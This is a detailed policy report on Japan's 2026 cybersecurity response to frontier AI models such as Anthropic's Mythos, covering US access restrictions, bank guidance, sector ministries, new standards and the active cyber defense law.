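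On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for organisations that already had Mythos Preview, and Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against hacking, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply.

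The order followed the discovery of a way around the safeguards, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research (2026). It covered Japanese users because they were foreign, although no one had accused Japan of misuse.

It is unclear exactly what Japan lost. Anthropic stated that its other models would remain available, which should have included Mythos Preview, the version Japan had received. Yet Katayama said on 24 June that the Mythos service was suspended and that she expected it to resume soon. She did not explain the discrepancy, but the Japanese users may have been moving to Mythos 5 when the order came.

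The interruption probably did little immediate damage. Katayama said on 16 June that Japan was still setting up its test environment, so the suspension was "not necessarily a major issue". According to the Financial Services Agency's transcript, she worried more about the three days in which anyone could have used Fable 5. She wanted the US government to explain whether this had increased the danger, and to treat Japan at least as well as any other country when sharing information. A similar order could have done much more damage later in the year, with tests under way and a serious flaw only partly repaired.

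The US government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. By then it had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company was still discussing its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, with the US government.

### Japan AISI's part

A country that tests AI models itself depends less on what their developers and foreign governments disclose. IPA reports that, under the package, Japan AISI is to give technical support, evaluate the safety of AI models and work with foreign institutes. Taira also expected it to support the Financial Services Agency alongside the National Cybersecurity Office. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Japan Revises AI Basic Plan Six Months In* (2026), a brief secondary account, a draft government plan of 19 June would probably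 have added the evaluation of frontier models' cyber abilities.

The institute was small for this work. In December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the ruling LDP's subcommittee on AI and web3 issued an emergency call to strengthen it. The subcommittee said the institute had 30 staff and called for 60, with the UK AISI as the benchmark. It asked every ministry to lend the institute staff, and wanted the institute to be able to pay experts more than civil servants earn. It also called for stable funding from the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry but named no amount. It is unclear whether the institute has since reached 60 staff.

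The subcommittee's main goal was for developers to commission Japan AISI to test frontier models before announcing or releasing them. The institute would at first rely on help from other public agencies and private organisations, and later do the testing alone. Early testing would give the government some warning. If Japan AISI had tested a model like Mythos a month before its announcement, officials could have started preparing the banks then.

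Japanese officials relied on British tests in the spring of 2026. Katayama, for example, justified the use of GPT-5.5 by citing the UK AISI's results. This was sensible, since the results were public and repeating the tests would have taken months. But the British tests simulated a generic company network, so they could not measure how a model would perform against software used mainly in Japan. A Japanese institute could build tests for that software if it had the staff and the vendors' cooperation.

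Secondments would add staff who know the regulated industries. They would do less to ease the shortage of people who can build a cyber range or judge whether an exploit works, which is presumably why the subcommittee also asked for higher pay.

### American partners or Japanese models

Taira wants Japan to work with American companies because he expects developers to stop releasing their most dangerous models to the public and to offer them only to trusted partners. A country outside that group would have to defend itself with weaker tools, he argues, so Japan should secure a place in it and join like-minded countries to improve its bargaining position. He told Jiji Press that companies could no longer make decisions about access alone and that these decisions required cooperation between the prime minister's office and the White House.

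Taira was confident that Japan could win this cooperation. His party had built relationships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over several years, and Japan had chosen lighter AI regulation than the European Union. A senior Anthropic official had promised him any help the company could give. All three companies made offers over the next five weeks, which partly justified his confidence.

*Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?* (Tanabe, 2026) also described the limits on Mythos as an early sign that advanced models were becoming strategic assets. This view can also support the opposite conclusion, because a government may withhold a strategic asset from its allies.

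After the June suspension, the Daiwa Institute of Research called on the Japanese government to use a wider range of suppliers and secure a domestic AI base. It also wanted Japan to help set the safety standards that American authorities and companies were drafting. It argued that companies should use several models and plan for losing one, much as they would for a power cut.

Matsumoto had already said that cyber defence would not rely on Mythos alone and that the government was also talking to Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Having several suppliers protects a bank if one fails, raises its prices or has a security breach, but gives much less protection against action by the US government, which has power over all four companies. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June US officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

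Building a defensive system in Japan with an American partner would only partly reduce Japan's dependence. Katayama mentioned such a project between OpenAI and Masayoshi Son, whose company, SoftBank, has invested in OpenAI. The data and some of the skills could stay in Japan, but the underlying model would presumably still be OpenAI's.

### The government's research programme

Japan also has its own research programme on advanced cyber defence. The Cabinet Office and economy ministry drew it up in October 2023 and revised it in April 2026. The programme can spend up to 37.6 billion yen over five years, or about 7.5 billion yen a year, on three areas of research. NEDO, a public body that funds industrial technology, runs it. The lead researchers must live in Japan, and their institutions must have research facilities there.

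One project uses AI to search for vulnerabilities. It includes fuzzing, in which a computer feeds a program many unusual inputs and watches for crashes. Trying every input would take far too long, so the researchers are to develop efficient ways to use limited computing power. They also plan to automate penetration tests, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. The software would choose each step by weighing its chance of success, the risk of detection and the likely gain.

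The programme's work on control systems may be the most useful part for infrastructure operators. Ordinary testing tools often don't work on pumps, turbines and their controllers, which use a wide range of hardware and communication protocols. Experts rely on experience instead, but there are too few of them to test everything. Under the programme, a manufacturer would supply a digital twin (a software copy of its equipment) and a precise description of how the equipment should behave. An AI system could then attack the copy before anyone installed the real equipment.

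The design would let testers add or exchange AI models through a standard interface. A pump manufacturer could use an American model while it was available and switch to another if it lost access. This would reduce dependence on any one model, even if Japan never built one as strong as Mythos.

The programme also calls for a Japanese generative AI model specialised in security that does not rely on other countries' technology. It is meant to help analysts share information and respond to attacks, so it would not directly replace Mythos for searching code. The plan sets a final target for the model but no interim one, which suggests that officials added it late.

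Most of the final targets are for fiscal 2028. The programme may reduce Japan's dependence by the end of the decade, but it could not supply what the banks needed in the summer of 2026. The budget also has to cover many other subjects, including encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

### Access in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have announced whether or when Japanese users regained Mythos. Anthropic's broader access programme, which began in October, may have given them another way to get access. Any Japanese company can buy Fable 5, but its safeguards restrict some work that professional testers would want to do.

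Japanese defenders could also use open-weight models. A bank can run one on its own computers without sending its code abroad, and no foreign government can switch it off. If the UK AISI's estimate of their progress was right, the best open-weight models had matched Mythos Preview on cyber tasks by November. On 24 April, Katayama had already doubted that restrictions would last and suggested that future systems might be as freely available as Linux (Financial Services Agency, 2026). In June she added that Japan would have to consider the risk of misuse if open models came from China.

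Defenders may also need the restricted models less than attackers would. Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was building exploits, while a defender mainly has to find and fix flaws. Taira noted that some earlier models could find vulnerabilities too, so Japan could begin without Mythos. Exploits still help a defender prove that a flaw is serious and decide what to patch first.

Neither the government nor the banks appear to have published any results from using Mythos, GPT-5.5-Cyber or CodeMender. In June Matsumoto, then digital minister, declined to discuss progress on the Mythos work, saying it was not a matter for the public. By November the Digital Agency's *Press room* listed a Minister Furukawa in his place. There are good reasons to keep unpatched flaws in a bank's systems secret, but the government could safely publish the total number of flaws found, the share that proved real and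 the average time to repair them. Anthropic has released similar totals for its own search.

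## Finance first, then the other sectors

Banks also received detailed advice before any other sector. The Financial Services Agency started its work on 24 April, more than three weeks before the ministries adopted Project YATA-Shield. The government's overview, which the health ministry reproduced, contains only one line on the plan to start with finance and then extend the work to other sectors. It gives no dates and does not list the methods those sectors should copy.

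### Why finance came first

Katayama explained her reasons to reporters on 24 April. Like the LDP's later annex, she noted that financial systems are connected and run in real time. She added that an attack could quickly disturb markets or damage confidence. She said other industries could not relax either, but according to the agency's transcript, she called the possible spread in finance "not comparable to that in other sectors".

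If attackers stopped transfers at a large bank, a manufacturer could be unable to pay its suppliers, and the suppliers' banks could miss money they needed to settle their own payments that day. Customers of other banks could start withdrawing cash, even though nothing was wrong with those banks. An attack on a food company can empty shelves, but it rarely makes people doubt every other food company. Katayama made a similar comparison, saying that attacks on logistics companies and manufacturers had delayed shipments without shaking confidence in the financial system.

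The chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors financial risks that could cross borders, gave a similar warning in August. He wrote to the G20 countries that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. He told firms to prepare for disruption at several institutions at once, or in technology they share, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026). No such attack had yet happened, so both warnings were based on how finance works. Katayama admitted in April that nobody knew exactly where or how the disruption would occur.

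How far the damage spreads is also only one way to rank sectors, since an attack on a hospital may affect no other hospital and still kill patients. Finance was also a convenient place to start because the big banks have money and specialists, and Katayama was already in contact with the US Treasury. But a pilot among the best-prepared organisations shows little about how the same methods would work in a small town.

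### The talks and the working group

The meeting of 24 April brought together the governor of the Bank of Japan, the presidents and security chiefs of the three megabanks, the head of the stock exchange group and an official from the National Cybersecurity Office, according to the Financial Services Agency's magazine. The banks said they were coping with daily attacks, but that no bank could work out the new threat alone. Katayama proposed the working group there, and everyone agreed.

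After her talks with Bessent on 11 and 12 May, Katayama told reporters that the US Treasury had made considerable progress over the previous two weeks on protocols with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and that the American side was moving towards sharing what it learned with Japan. The transcript records no signed agreement. Katayama thought China could catch up within six months or a year. She believed that she and Bessent agreed that Western partners needed to stop hostile users from turning such models into weapons.

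Okasaka reported that the working group first met on 14 May, chaired by Mizuho's security chief, Osamu Terai. The Financial Services Agency's *Working Group under the "Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures"* (2026) lists 36 members: six financial institutions, 12 technology companies, 14 industry bodies and four public bodies. The agency acted as secretariat and kept the discussions secret.

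The technology companies included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, along with NTT Data, Fujitsu, Hitachi and other contractors that build and maintain systems for Japanese banks. Katayama had wanted the IT industry to take part because its engineers would distribute most of the patches. Small banks and cooperatives took part through their associations. No credit card company or card association was on the list, although card payments also run in real time. The economy ministry supervises the card industry, so the boundary between ministries probably mattered more in this case than the technical connections.

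### The advice of 22 May

The group finished its advice in eight days. On 22 May, four senior officials of the Financial Services Agency and an executive director of the Bank of Japan sent it to financial institutions as a joint request. The agency's *Request Regarding "Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions"* (2026) contains nine measures and, in a footnote, a rough timetable of one month. The agency did not ask banks to report when they had finished. Even so, the request was more specific than the package, which had no deadline.

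The first measure is to treat the threat as a matter for top executives, and the second is for them to choose which services to protect first. Internet banking and other important services that outsiders can reach online should usually come first. For those services, a bank should know exactly which software it runs, close unnecessary network ports, delete surplus administrator accounts, install overdue patches and replace products that no longer receive patches. This work makes an attack harder and the next patch quicker to install.

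The agency considered it unrealistic to expand IT departments much in a short time. It advised banks to review their projects and borrow people from other IT teams, and to make sure their maintenance contracts covered patching at night and on holidays.

A vendor contract is of limited use to a bank if the vendor has promised the same engineers to its other clients. Suppose a vendor has 12 engineers and serves ten banks, and an urgent patch takes two engineers a full night at each bank. Six banks get the patch on the first night and four wait until the second. The agency therefore told banks to check their vendors' capacity for such a rush, and to agree in advance which patches could wait and who in the bank would accept the risk.

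The agency warned against relying on CVSS, a common severity scale from 0 to 10, to rank flaws, because attackers increasingly exploit flaws with low scores. It advised banks to estimate instead how each flaw could affect their own services and how likely an attack was to succeed. Mythos Preview's results with Windows flaws in June supported this advice.

The agency also suggested that banks consider testing patches less thoroughly before installing them, and warned executives that this could cause more outages. Japanese banks normally have strong reasons to avoid outages, so an engineer who installs a lightly tested patch needs to know that the bank's president has accepted the risk.

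For banks that couldn't patch quickly, the agency recommended virtual patching through a cloud-based firewall. It also recommended dividing networks, requiring administrators to give a second proof of identity, and installing software that detects intruders on individual computers. These were emergency steps. In the longer term, the agency wanted banks to automate much of their handling of security flaws.

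The last measure was to share information through Financials ISAC Japan, the industry's mutual-aid group for cybersecurity, because no single bank could follow all the news about frontier AI.

### Closing a service before attackers do

The most drastic advice was to prepare for suspending services. Two days before the request, Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Financial System Shutdown in Mythos Attack* reported that the group was considering suspension if an attacker used a model to find far more flaws than a bank could patch. In the final version, the agency told top executives to treat suspending their priority services as a contingency option and to settle the criteria and procedure beforehand, but it did not set the criteria itself.

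For example, a vendor might release a patch for a bank's internet-banking software at six on a Friday evening. Full testing would take five days, but an exploit could appear by midnight. The bank could close internet banking at nine, test the most important functions overnight, install the patch and reopen at six in the morning. Customers would lose nine hours of online access, though cash machines would keep working, and the bank would avoid five days of exposure.

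Shutting down a system that settles payments between banks is harder to justify, because it would stop other institutions' payments too. An unexplained shutdown could also cause the loss of confidence that Katayama feared, which is a strong reason to prepare the customer announcement along with the technical procedure.

The agency applied the same advice to systems that several banks run jointly. Patching or suspending such a system affects all of the banks at once, so they and the system's operator need to agree in advance on who decides.

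In *金融機関は AI 攻撃を AI で防げるのか*, an analysis from the Dai-ichi Life group's research institute, Kashiwamura (2026) argued that what matters is whether the financial system as a whole can keep working, and that banks should not be judged on whether they can block every AI attack. A planned suspension fits that view because a bank stops one service for a night to protect the others.

It is less clear how well small institutions could follow the advice. When a reporter asked in April about regional banks and other small lenders, Katayama said the agency supervised all of them and could not allow a loss of confidence, but she described no extra help. On 4 June the agency passed the request on to the national association of credit cooperatives. It was the tenth of 23 items at a meeting that also covered mortgages and money laundering.

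The agency issued a notice on 9 October, after intruders had stolen customer data, including images of driving licences, from online services. It told financial institutions to check their defences again, including their suppliers and incident response plans. It also asked them to look more carefully at the identity documents and photographs that customers send in. From April 2027 banks will, as a rule, have to read the chip in a document instead of accepting a picture, and the agency asked them to switch as early as possible. A thief could use a licence image stolen from any company to try to open a bank account, so banks also depend on security outside their sector.

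### The other ministries

The communications ministry held its meeting on 21 May, three days after the package. Representatives of telecoms carriers, commercial broadcasters, the public broadcaster NHK, Japan Post and the National Governors' Association attended, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Raises Concerns over Advanced AI, Urges Measures* (2026). Communications Minister Yoshimasa Hayashi asked the participants to do more to prevent outages and leaks. The president of the telecoms company NTT supported basic precautions and the use of AI for defence.

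Local governments received something more concrete on 4 August, when Hayashi wrote to governors and mayors, asking them to take the lead and to secure money and staff with central government support, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Local Govts Asked to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026). MLex's *Japan asks local governments to strengthen AI cyberdefenses* (2026) reported that his ministry also planned more training and a nationwide system to check municipalities for vulnerabilities. These steps partly made up for the municipal measure that the ministries had left out of the package in May.

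The health ministry arranged a closed one-hour meeting with medical institutions for 22 May. On 27 May it asked prefectures to check whether hospitals and clinics were protecting their patient records, medical devices and internal networks. Tokyo's metropolitan government forwarded the notice on 9 June. Shiga prefecture sent it on 11 June to associations of doctors, dentists, pharmacists, nurses and hospitals, which then had to tell their members. A hospital in Shiga that depended on this route received the notice at least 24 days after the original advisory of 18 May, by which time most of a bank's one-month timetable had passed.

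The health ministry followed up with more practical material. On 29 June it issued a new security checklist for hospitals and pharmacies alongside a revised guideline on medical information systems. The next day it announced online courses for managers, system administrators and beginners, and practical training on real equipment. It also urged public health centre staff to take its course on using the checklist during on-site inspections under the Medical Care Act, which are harder for hospitals to ignore than notices.

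The transport ministry's meeting with six sectors on 28 May was scheduled to last 30 minutes, which allowed an average of at most five minutes per sector. One person represented each sector. The heads of All Nippon Airways and Narita Airport represented aviation and airports, and the head of the national waterworks association represented water suppliers.

The ministry promised support desks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges Transport Firms to Guard against AI Misuse* (2026), and these may prove more useful than the meeting. The ministry's services include advice on any security question, on-site help in the first stage of an attack, a self-inspection checklist and incident response training. It also offers to assess an operator's weak points from publicly available information and to watch social media for early signs of trouble. A small operator without a security team could use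 nearly all of this.

Of these sectors, ports came closest to copying the banks' working group. Port operators had reported a shortage of staff with security knowledge, so the ministry's ports bureau arranged the first meeting of a liaison group for 26 June, with experts from JPCERT/CC. The agenda included the results of publicly funded vulnerability checks and exercises.

After the joint advisory of 18 May, the economy ministry does not appear to have published separate advice on AI-enabled attacks for its five sectors: electricity, gas, chemicals, credit cards and petroleum.

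All 15 sectors received the May advisory. The table shows what else their ministries are publicly known to have provided.

| Sector | Meeting on the AI threat | Later advice or support |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 24 April, working group from 14 May | Nine measures with a one-month guide (22 May), new checks (9 October) |
| Information and communications | 21 May | None known |
| Government services | 21 May, through the governors' association | Letter on money and staff, planned vulnerability checks (4 August) |
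| Medical care | 22 May | Notice (27 May), checklist (29 June), training |
| Water | 28 May | Supplement for water utilities, support desk |
| Aviation, airports, railways, logistics | 28 May | Support desk, checklist, help on site |
| Ports | 28 May | The same support, liaison group (26 June) |
| Electricity, gas, chemicals, credit cards, petroleum | Minister's talks with infrastructure operators, announced 1 May | None known |

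The ministries held meetings quickly but were much slower to extend the finance model, in which operators, vendors and AI developers worked out advice together. The list for the transport meeting included none of the AI developers or large contractors from the banks' group.

### What hospitals and waterworks can copy

Some of the banks' measures cost little and require neither a restricted AI model nor a security team. A provincial hospital with one administrator can list its most important systems, delete old accounts, decide who may disconnect the patient-record system, and ask its vendor whether the maintenance contract covers weekend nights.

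Other measures assume resources that small operators don't have. A bank can borrow engineers from another IT team, but a waterworks with two IT employees has no other team. If its vendor charges extra for night work, the town has to find the money. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that small towns and utilities in the United States also lack the staff and basic defences to meet the new threat, while big banks are working hard to strengthen their defences.

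*医師会共同利用施設のサイバーセキュリティ* (Sakaguchi, 2026) reports a survey of 225 hospitals, check-up centres and laboratories run by local medical associations in Japan, of which 135 replied. Their defences had improved over five years in most respects, but not in funding. None reported a ransomware infection in the previous three years, although some had found viruses on their computers. The survey predates Mythos Preview, and facilities with poor security may have been less willing to answer. It still suggests that money to carry out basic precautions would help hospitals more than another reminder of them.

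Shorter tests are also more dangerous outside finance. A bank can usually correct a transfer botched by a faulty patch, but a hospital can't undo a wrong dose, and a waterworks can't call back improperly treated water it has already pumped. Hospitals and waterworks could reasonably test less before patching office computers and public websites, but not before patching the systems that control medicines or pumps.

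These operators also cannot simply suspend their main service. A hospital can close online booking for a night, but it has to keep treating emergencies, so it needs paper forms and staff who have practised using them. Isolation is more useful for hospitals and waterworks than the banks' plan to close a service.

The parts of the finance model most worth copying are its shared systems and the inclusion of vendors in the working group. If 50 small hospitals use the same patient-record service, one well-staffed operator can test and install a patch for all of them, although a successful attack on that operator would also affect all 50. The government's July plan to share staff and systems among hospitals and local governments takes a similar approach. Fujitsu and NEC, both members of the banks' group, already sell systems to hospitals and municipalities. The health ministry could bring them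 together with hospitals without waiting for each hospital to hire its own specialists.

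## From requests to standards and legal duties

In their advisory of 18 May, the National Cybersecurity Office and its partner ministries only asked operators to act, so an operator that ignored it broke no new law. Two later steps gave some of their requests more force. On 31 July the Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters adopted the Unified Standard, which sets out what each ministry's security rules for its sectors must contain. On 1 October the main duties of the active cyber defense law took effect for large operators. Parliament had passed that law 11 months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it was not a response to the model.

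### The Unified Standard

Until July the government relied on its action plan for critical infrastructure, which encouraged operators to protect themselves voluntarily. Shimizu and Ishikawa describe three gaps in that system:

- There was no common level of security, so a bank and a port company could both follow the plan and still be very unequally protected.
- The plan did not name individual operators.
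- It left out some companies designated under the Economic Security Promotion Act.

The Unified Standard lists measures that the rules for every sector must contain. About once a year, the NCO and the supervising ministries will write implementation plans that take account of each sector's circumstances and existing laws. In these plans, each ministry must identify the operators it wants to act, and Shimizu and Ishikawa expect the ministries to name them. Companies designated under the Economic Security Promotion Act will also, in principle, count as critical infrastructure.

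That last change probably explains why the standard lists 16 sectors, adding postal services to the earlier 15, since Japan Post was already a designated company.

| Area | Main measures that sector rules must contain |
|---|---|
| Governance | Security policy, treatment of cyber risk as a business risk, money and staff, an incident response team, audits, supplier checks |
| Identification | Classification of information, news of threats and flaws, risk assessment, vulnerability management |
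| Protection | Access control, encryption keys, backups and restoration tests, secure development, logs, remote work and remote control, cloud services |
| Detection | Continuous monitoring, analysis of suspicious events |
| Response and recovery | Continuity plans that include cyberattacks and supplier failures, incident reports, restoration, crisis management |
| New technology and threats | Measures against faster and larger attacks that misuse AI |

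The Strategic Headquarters assumed that nobody can block every attack and that operators must therefore keep the damage within tolerable limits. Much of the list repeats the basic measures in the May advisory, but it gives more attention to audits, encryption keys and cloud services.

The item on AI is the one most directly linked to Project YATA-Shield, but it is also the vaguest. Shimizu and Ishikawa summarize it in one general line, with no time limit for patches. One ministry could therefore write a demanding rule while another merely repeats that line.

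### How the standard reaches a waterworks

The Strategic Headquarters adopted the standard under Article 26 of the Basic Act on Cybersecurity, while the action plan rests on Article 14, according to the communications ministry's slides of 8 June, *重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準への対応について* (2026). The new standard mainly binds government bodies. It requires the transport ministry to make plans and write rules, but places no direct duties on waterworks.

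For a large waterworks, the process would work roughly like this. The transport ministry names the utility in its yearly plan, then revises its security guideline for water suppliers, for example by adding regular tests of restoring data from backups. The utility changes its own procedures to match. The ministry and the NCO review progress and adjust the next year's plan.

The ministry's power to compel the utility depends on the laws that already govern the sector. Rules under the Medical Care Act require hospitals and clinics to take appropriate cybersecurity steps, and the communications ministry can order telecoms carriers to improve their business practices, according to Chambers. A guideline that explains a legal duty has more force than one that does not. The Unified Standard could therefore give all 16 sectors similar rules that are more binding in some sectors than in others.

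It may also take a while to reach them. The Strategic Headquarters issued earlier guidance on sector rules on 4 July 2023, but the transport ministry did not revise its railway guideline to reflect it until 18 April 2024, more than nine months later. At the same pace, railways would get rules based on the Unified Standard in May 2027, a year after Takaichi's order.

Local governments may need to change their approach more. The communications ministry's guideline for them focuses on keeping attackers out. In June, officials considered adding advice on what to do once an attacker gets in, including constant monitoring and better records of how systems are set up. They planned to revise the guideline in October 2026 or later.

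### The planned start in October

In August the NCO published draft guidelines to help ministries and industry groups turn the standard into detailed rules. The guidelines contained 150 measures, and the government planned to finalise them by the end of September, according to Jiji Press. The draft also recommended cyber insurance, discouraged ransom payments and called for defences that keep up with attacks using advanced AI models, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Japan Outlines Measures to Protect Infrastructure From Cyberattacks* (2026).

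Some companies wanted the draft to be more detailed. In *「安全基準等策定ガイドライン（案）」に対する意見*, the Japan Foreign Trade Council (2026), which represents trading companies, asked the NCO to recommend keeping backups on several kinds of media, at a distant site and in storage that nobody can overwrite. An intruder with an administrator's password can delete an ordinary backup. The council also wanted rules for the accounts that programs use to log in to other programs, because these can have excessive privileges and attackers increasingly target them. No employee uses these accounts, so odd activity on them can go unnoticed.

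It is unclear whether the Unified Standard took effect in October as planned. Jiji Press reported in July that the government would apply it from October, together with the active cyber defense system, and in September Shimizu and Ishikawa expected the same. The cyber defense system started on 1 October, but the government does not appear to have announced the start of the standard. Even if the standard started on time, operators would notice little until their ministries revised the sector rules.

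### Threat hunting, the annual plan and the AI plan

The Strategic Headquarters adopted three other documents on 31 July. One revises the action plan to fit the new standard, and another is a basic policy on threat hunting. According to Jiji Press, the headquarters' secretariat said attackers had sometimes placed malware in control systems at the deepest level of a network, where it stayed hidden for a long time.

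The threat-hunting policy covers government bodies, infrastructure operators and other companies whose loss of important information could seriously harm the country. The government will use mock attacks to train staff in energy, transport, logistics, communications and finance, and will exchange detection methods with friendly countries. Jiji's list of industries for this training does not include hospitals or waterworks, although the policy also covers operators in those sectors. The policy offers help but does not require any company to hunt for intruders.

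The remaining document, *Cybersecurity 2026*, reviews the previous fiscal year and sets out a plan for the current one. Its top priorities are Project YATA-Shield and the cybersecurity part of the government's growth strategy, which includes a scheme to evaluate the security of companies in supply chains, wider certification of internet-connected products and a system for recognising trustworthy security services. A small waterworks that cannot judge a supplier's security itself could use these ratings when it buys equipment. The plan assigns work to ministries but creates no duties for the waterworks or its supplier.

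At the meeting, Takaichi said attacks "do not wait for our preparations". She told ministers to do more to respond to advances in AI, speed up work under the active cyber defense law and make society as a whole more resilient.

Two weeks earlier, the cabinet had revised its seven-month-old national AI plan. The revised plan calls for a much stronger Japan AISI and for domestic AI that addresses Japan's own problems, Jiji Press reported. It also warns against relying too heavily on particular countries or companies. The cabinet adopted the warning two weeks after the US government lifted export controls that had interrupted access to Anthropic's newest models, though it may have had other reasons for doing so. Japan will struggle to become independent quickly, because the cabinet also expects Japan AISI to grow stronger by working with foreign governments and AI developers.

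### The active cyber defense law

The active cyber defense law consists of two acts that parliament passed on 16 May 2025. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba's minority government hurried them through after a series of serious attacks, according to Kyodo News' *Japan pushes preemptive cyber defense, calls on firms to act* (2025). One early warning was the MirrorFace campaign, which began around 2019 and used software flaws to attack chipmakers, IT companies and universities. Japanese authorities suspected Chinese involvement.

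One act covers reports from operators, information sharing and the use of communications data. The other amends the laws on the police and the Self-Defense Forces so that both forces can act against attackers' servers. The acts' provisions take effect at different times.

| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | The NCO replaces NISC |
| 1 April 2026 | The independent oversight commission begins |
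| 1 October 2026 | Incident reports, registration of equipment, action against attackers' servers |
| 31 March 2027 | Deadline for registering equipment that operators already used on 1 October |
| By 23 November 2027 | The state's use of communications data |

November 2027 is a legal deadline, so the government could start earlier. *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), a report by the threat intelligence vendor Recorded Future, treats it as the actual starting date, but TV Asahi (2026) reported in *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始* that the government was aiming for autumn.

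### Who has to report

Watanabe (2026), a lawyer at the firm Miyake, writes in *サイバー対処能力強化法* that a company has the new duties if the government has designated it under the Economic Security Promotion Act and it uses a computer whose failure or misuse could affect its essential equipment. On 1 July 2026 there were 258 designated companies and public bodies, in 15 fields that only partly match the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The 15 fields do not include chemicals, medical care or government services.

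The thresholds for designation are high. A water supplier generally has to serve more than a million people, and a railway needs at least 1,000 kilometres of passenger lines. Banks qualify with 10 trillion yen in deposits, ten million accounts or 10,000 cash machines. The list therefore includes Tokyo's waterworks but not a city waterworks with two IT employees.

No hospital has these duties yet. Parliament has extended the Economic Security Promotion Act to medical care, but the extension may not take effect until December 2027. The government intends to designate advanced hospitals first, and small provincial hospitals will probably not be covered even then.

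The second test is broad. It can cover the remote-access gateway through which an attacker could enter, the system that checks passwords, and machines on the same part of the network as the essential equipment. A cloud service can also count, because the legal criterion is who uses a system, not who owns it. Each operator has to work out for itself which of its computers qualify.

### Reports and the equipment register

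A designated operator must tell its ministry which products it uses in these systems and who made them. It has four months to register a new product. If a popular gateway turns out to be vulnerable, officials could use the register to find the operators that have it and warn them directly, instead of sending everyone a general notice. But the register may be far from complete until the end of March 2027, because operators do not have to list their existing equipment before then.

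The operator must also report attacks to its ministry and, through the NCO, to the prime minister. It must send a first report "promptly" after recognising an incident and a detailed one within 30 days. In a July draft guide, "promptly" meant three to five days for ransomware and most other attacks, and as soon as possible for attacks that flood a system with traffic. For some important devices, operators may have to report even failed attacks. The Cabinet Office and seven ministries issued the final guide on the day the duties began.

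The time limit starts when the operator can reasonably conclude that a reportable incident has happened. An automatic alarm alone does not start it. In Watanabe's example, a cloud provider notices suspicious traffic on Monday but tells its customer only on Thursday. If the customer recognises the incident that day and takes the full five days to report it, the government hears about it the following Tuesday, eight days after the provider noticed the traffic. An attacker who can build an exploit in hours could have attacked many other operators by then. Watanabe advises operators to write notification times, a 24-hour contact and access to logs into their contracts.

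The penalties are mild. A company that fails to report commits an offence only if the government orders it to correct the failure and it disobeys. The fine is then up to 2 million yen. Refusing to supply required documents or making a false report carries a fine of up to 300,000 yen. These sums are small for a bank with 10 trillion yen in deposits, so compliance probably depends more on the bank's relationship with its regulator.

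The government has tried to make reporting easier. Victims used to fill in separate forms for their ministry, the police and the privacy regulator, but since October 2025 they have been able to use common forms for ransomware and traffic-flooding attacks, according to Sato (2026), a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, in *「能動的サイバー防御」で組織は何に備えるべきか*. The law also provides for a new council in which officials and operators can share secrets. Members must in principle supply material the council requests, and those who leak or misuse the secrets face up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 1 million yen.

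Suppliers have weaker duties. If a flaw in a product threatens an important system, a minister can ask the supplier, even one abroad, to take the necessary measures. The supplier must also try to answer requests for reports and documents. These provisions give a ministry a formal way to approach an American software company, which the May advisory did not, but they do not set a deadline for a patch.

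Recorded Future expects attackers to turn to targets outside the reporting duty, such as foreign subsidiaries, smaller suppliers and employees' personal accounts. It does not expect the total number of attacks to fall. If it is right, the voluntary advice matters most for companies the law does not cover, which often have the fewest staff to follow it.

### Action against attackers' servers

Since 1 October, the police and the Self-Defense Forces have been allowed to hack into a server and delete the harmful programs on it when they detect signs of a major attack, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026). Private companies gained no such right, so a bank that breaks into an attacker's server may still be committing a crime.

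An expert panel had proposed that the police lead in responding to attacks on the government and important infrastructure, with the Self-Defense Forces joining when necessary, MLex's *Japanese panel proposes legal measures to introduce active cyberdefense* (2024) reported. The authorities may act only when they must respond quickly to prevent or reduce serious harm, according to *New Legislation Signals Japan’s Shift to “Active” Cyber Defense*. One official compared the new power to the ability to strike enemy bases, TV Asahi reported.

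Suppose a criminal group controls infected computers at several power companies through a rented server in another country. If the police delete the control program, the infected computers stop receiving orders, and the companies gain time to remove the malware. The companies still need to patch the flaws the group used, because it can rent another server, perhaps within hours.

The server may also belong to an innocent company whose defences failed. Action in another country raises difficult questions about sovereignty, as the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* points out.

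The independent oversight commission is the main check on these operations. Sato says it must approve them before the government acts, while Tuoi Tre News says it assesses whether the government's actions were appropriate. It may do both. The powers were about five weeks old when the government announced an emergency package in November after a wave of break-ins, SecurityWeek reported.

### Communications data and privacy

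Incident reports show officials only what operators have noticed, so the law will also let the state analyse internet traffic. For example, if three operators report attacks from the same foreign address, analysts could look for other Japanese computers that have contacted it and warn their owners. Foreign traffic and incident reports are meant to be the system's two main sources of information, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law*. The government has to rely on the reports until the powers to analyse traffic take effect, which could be almost 14 months after the reporting duty begins.

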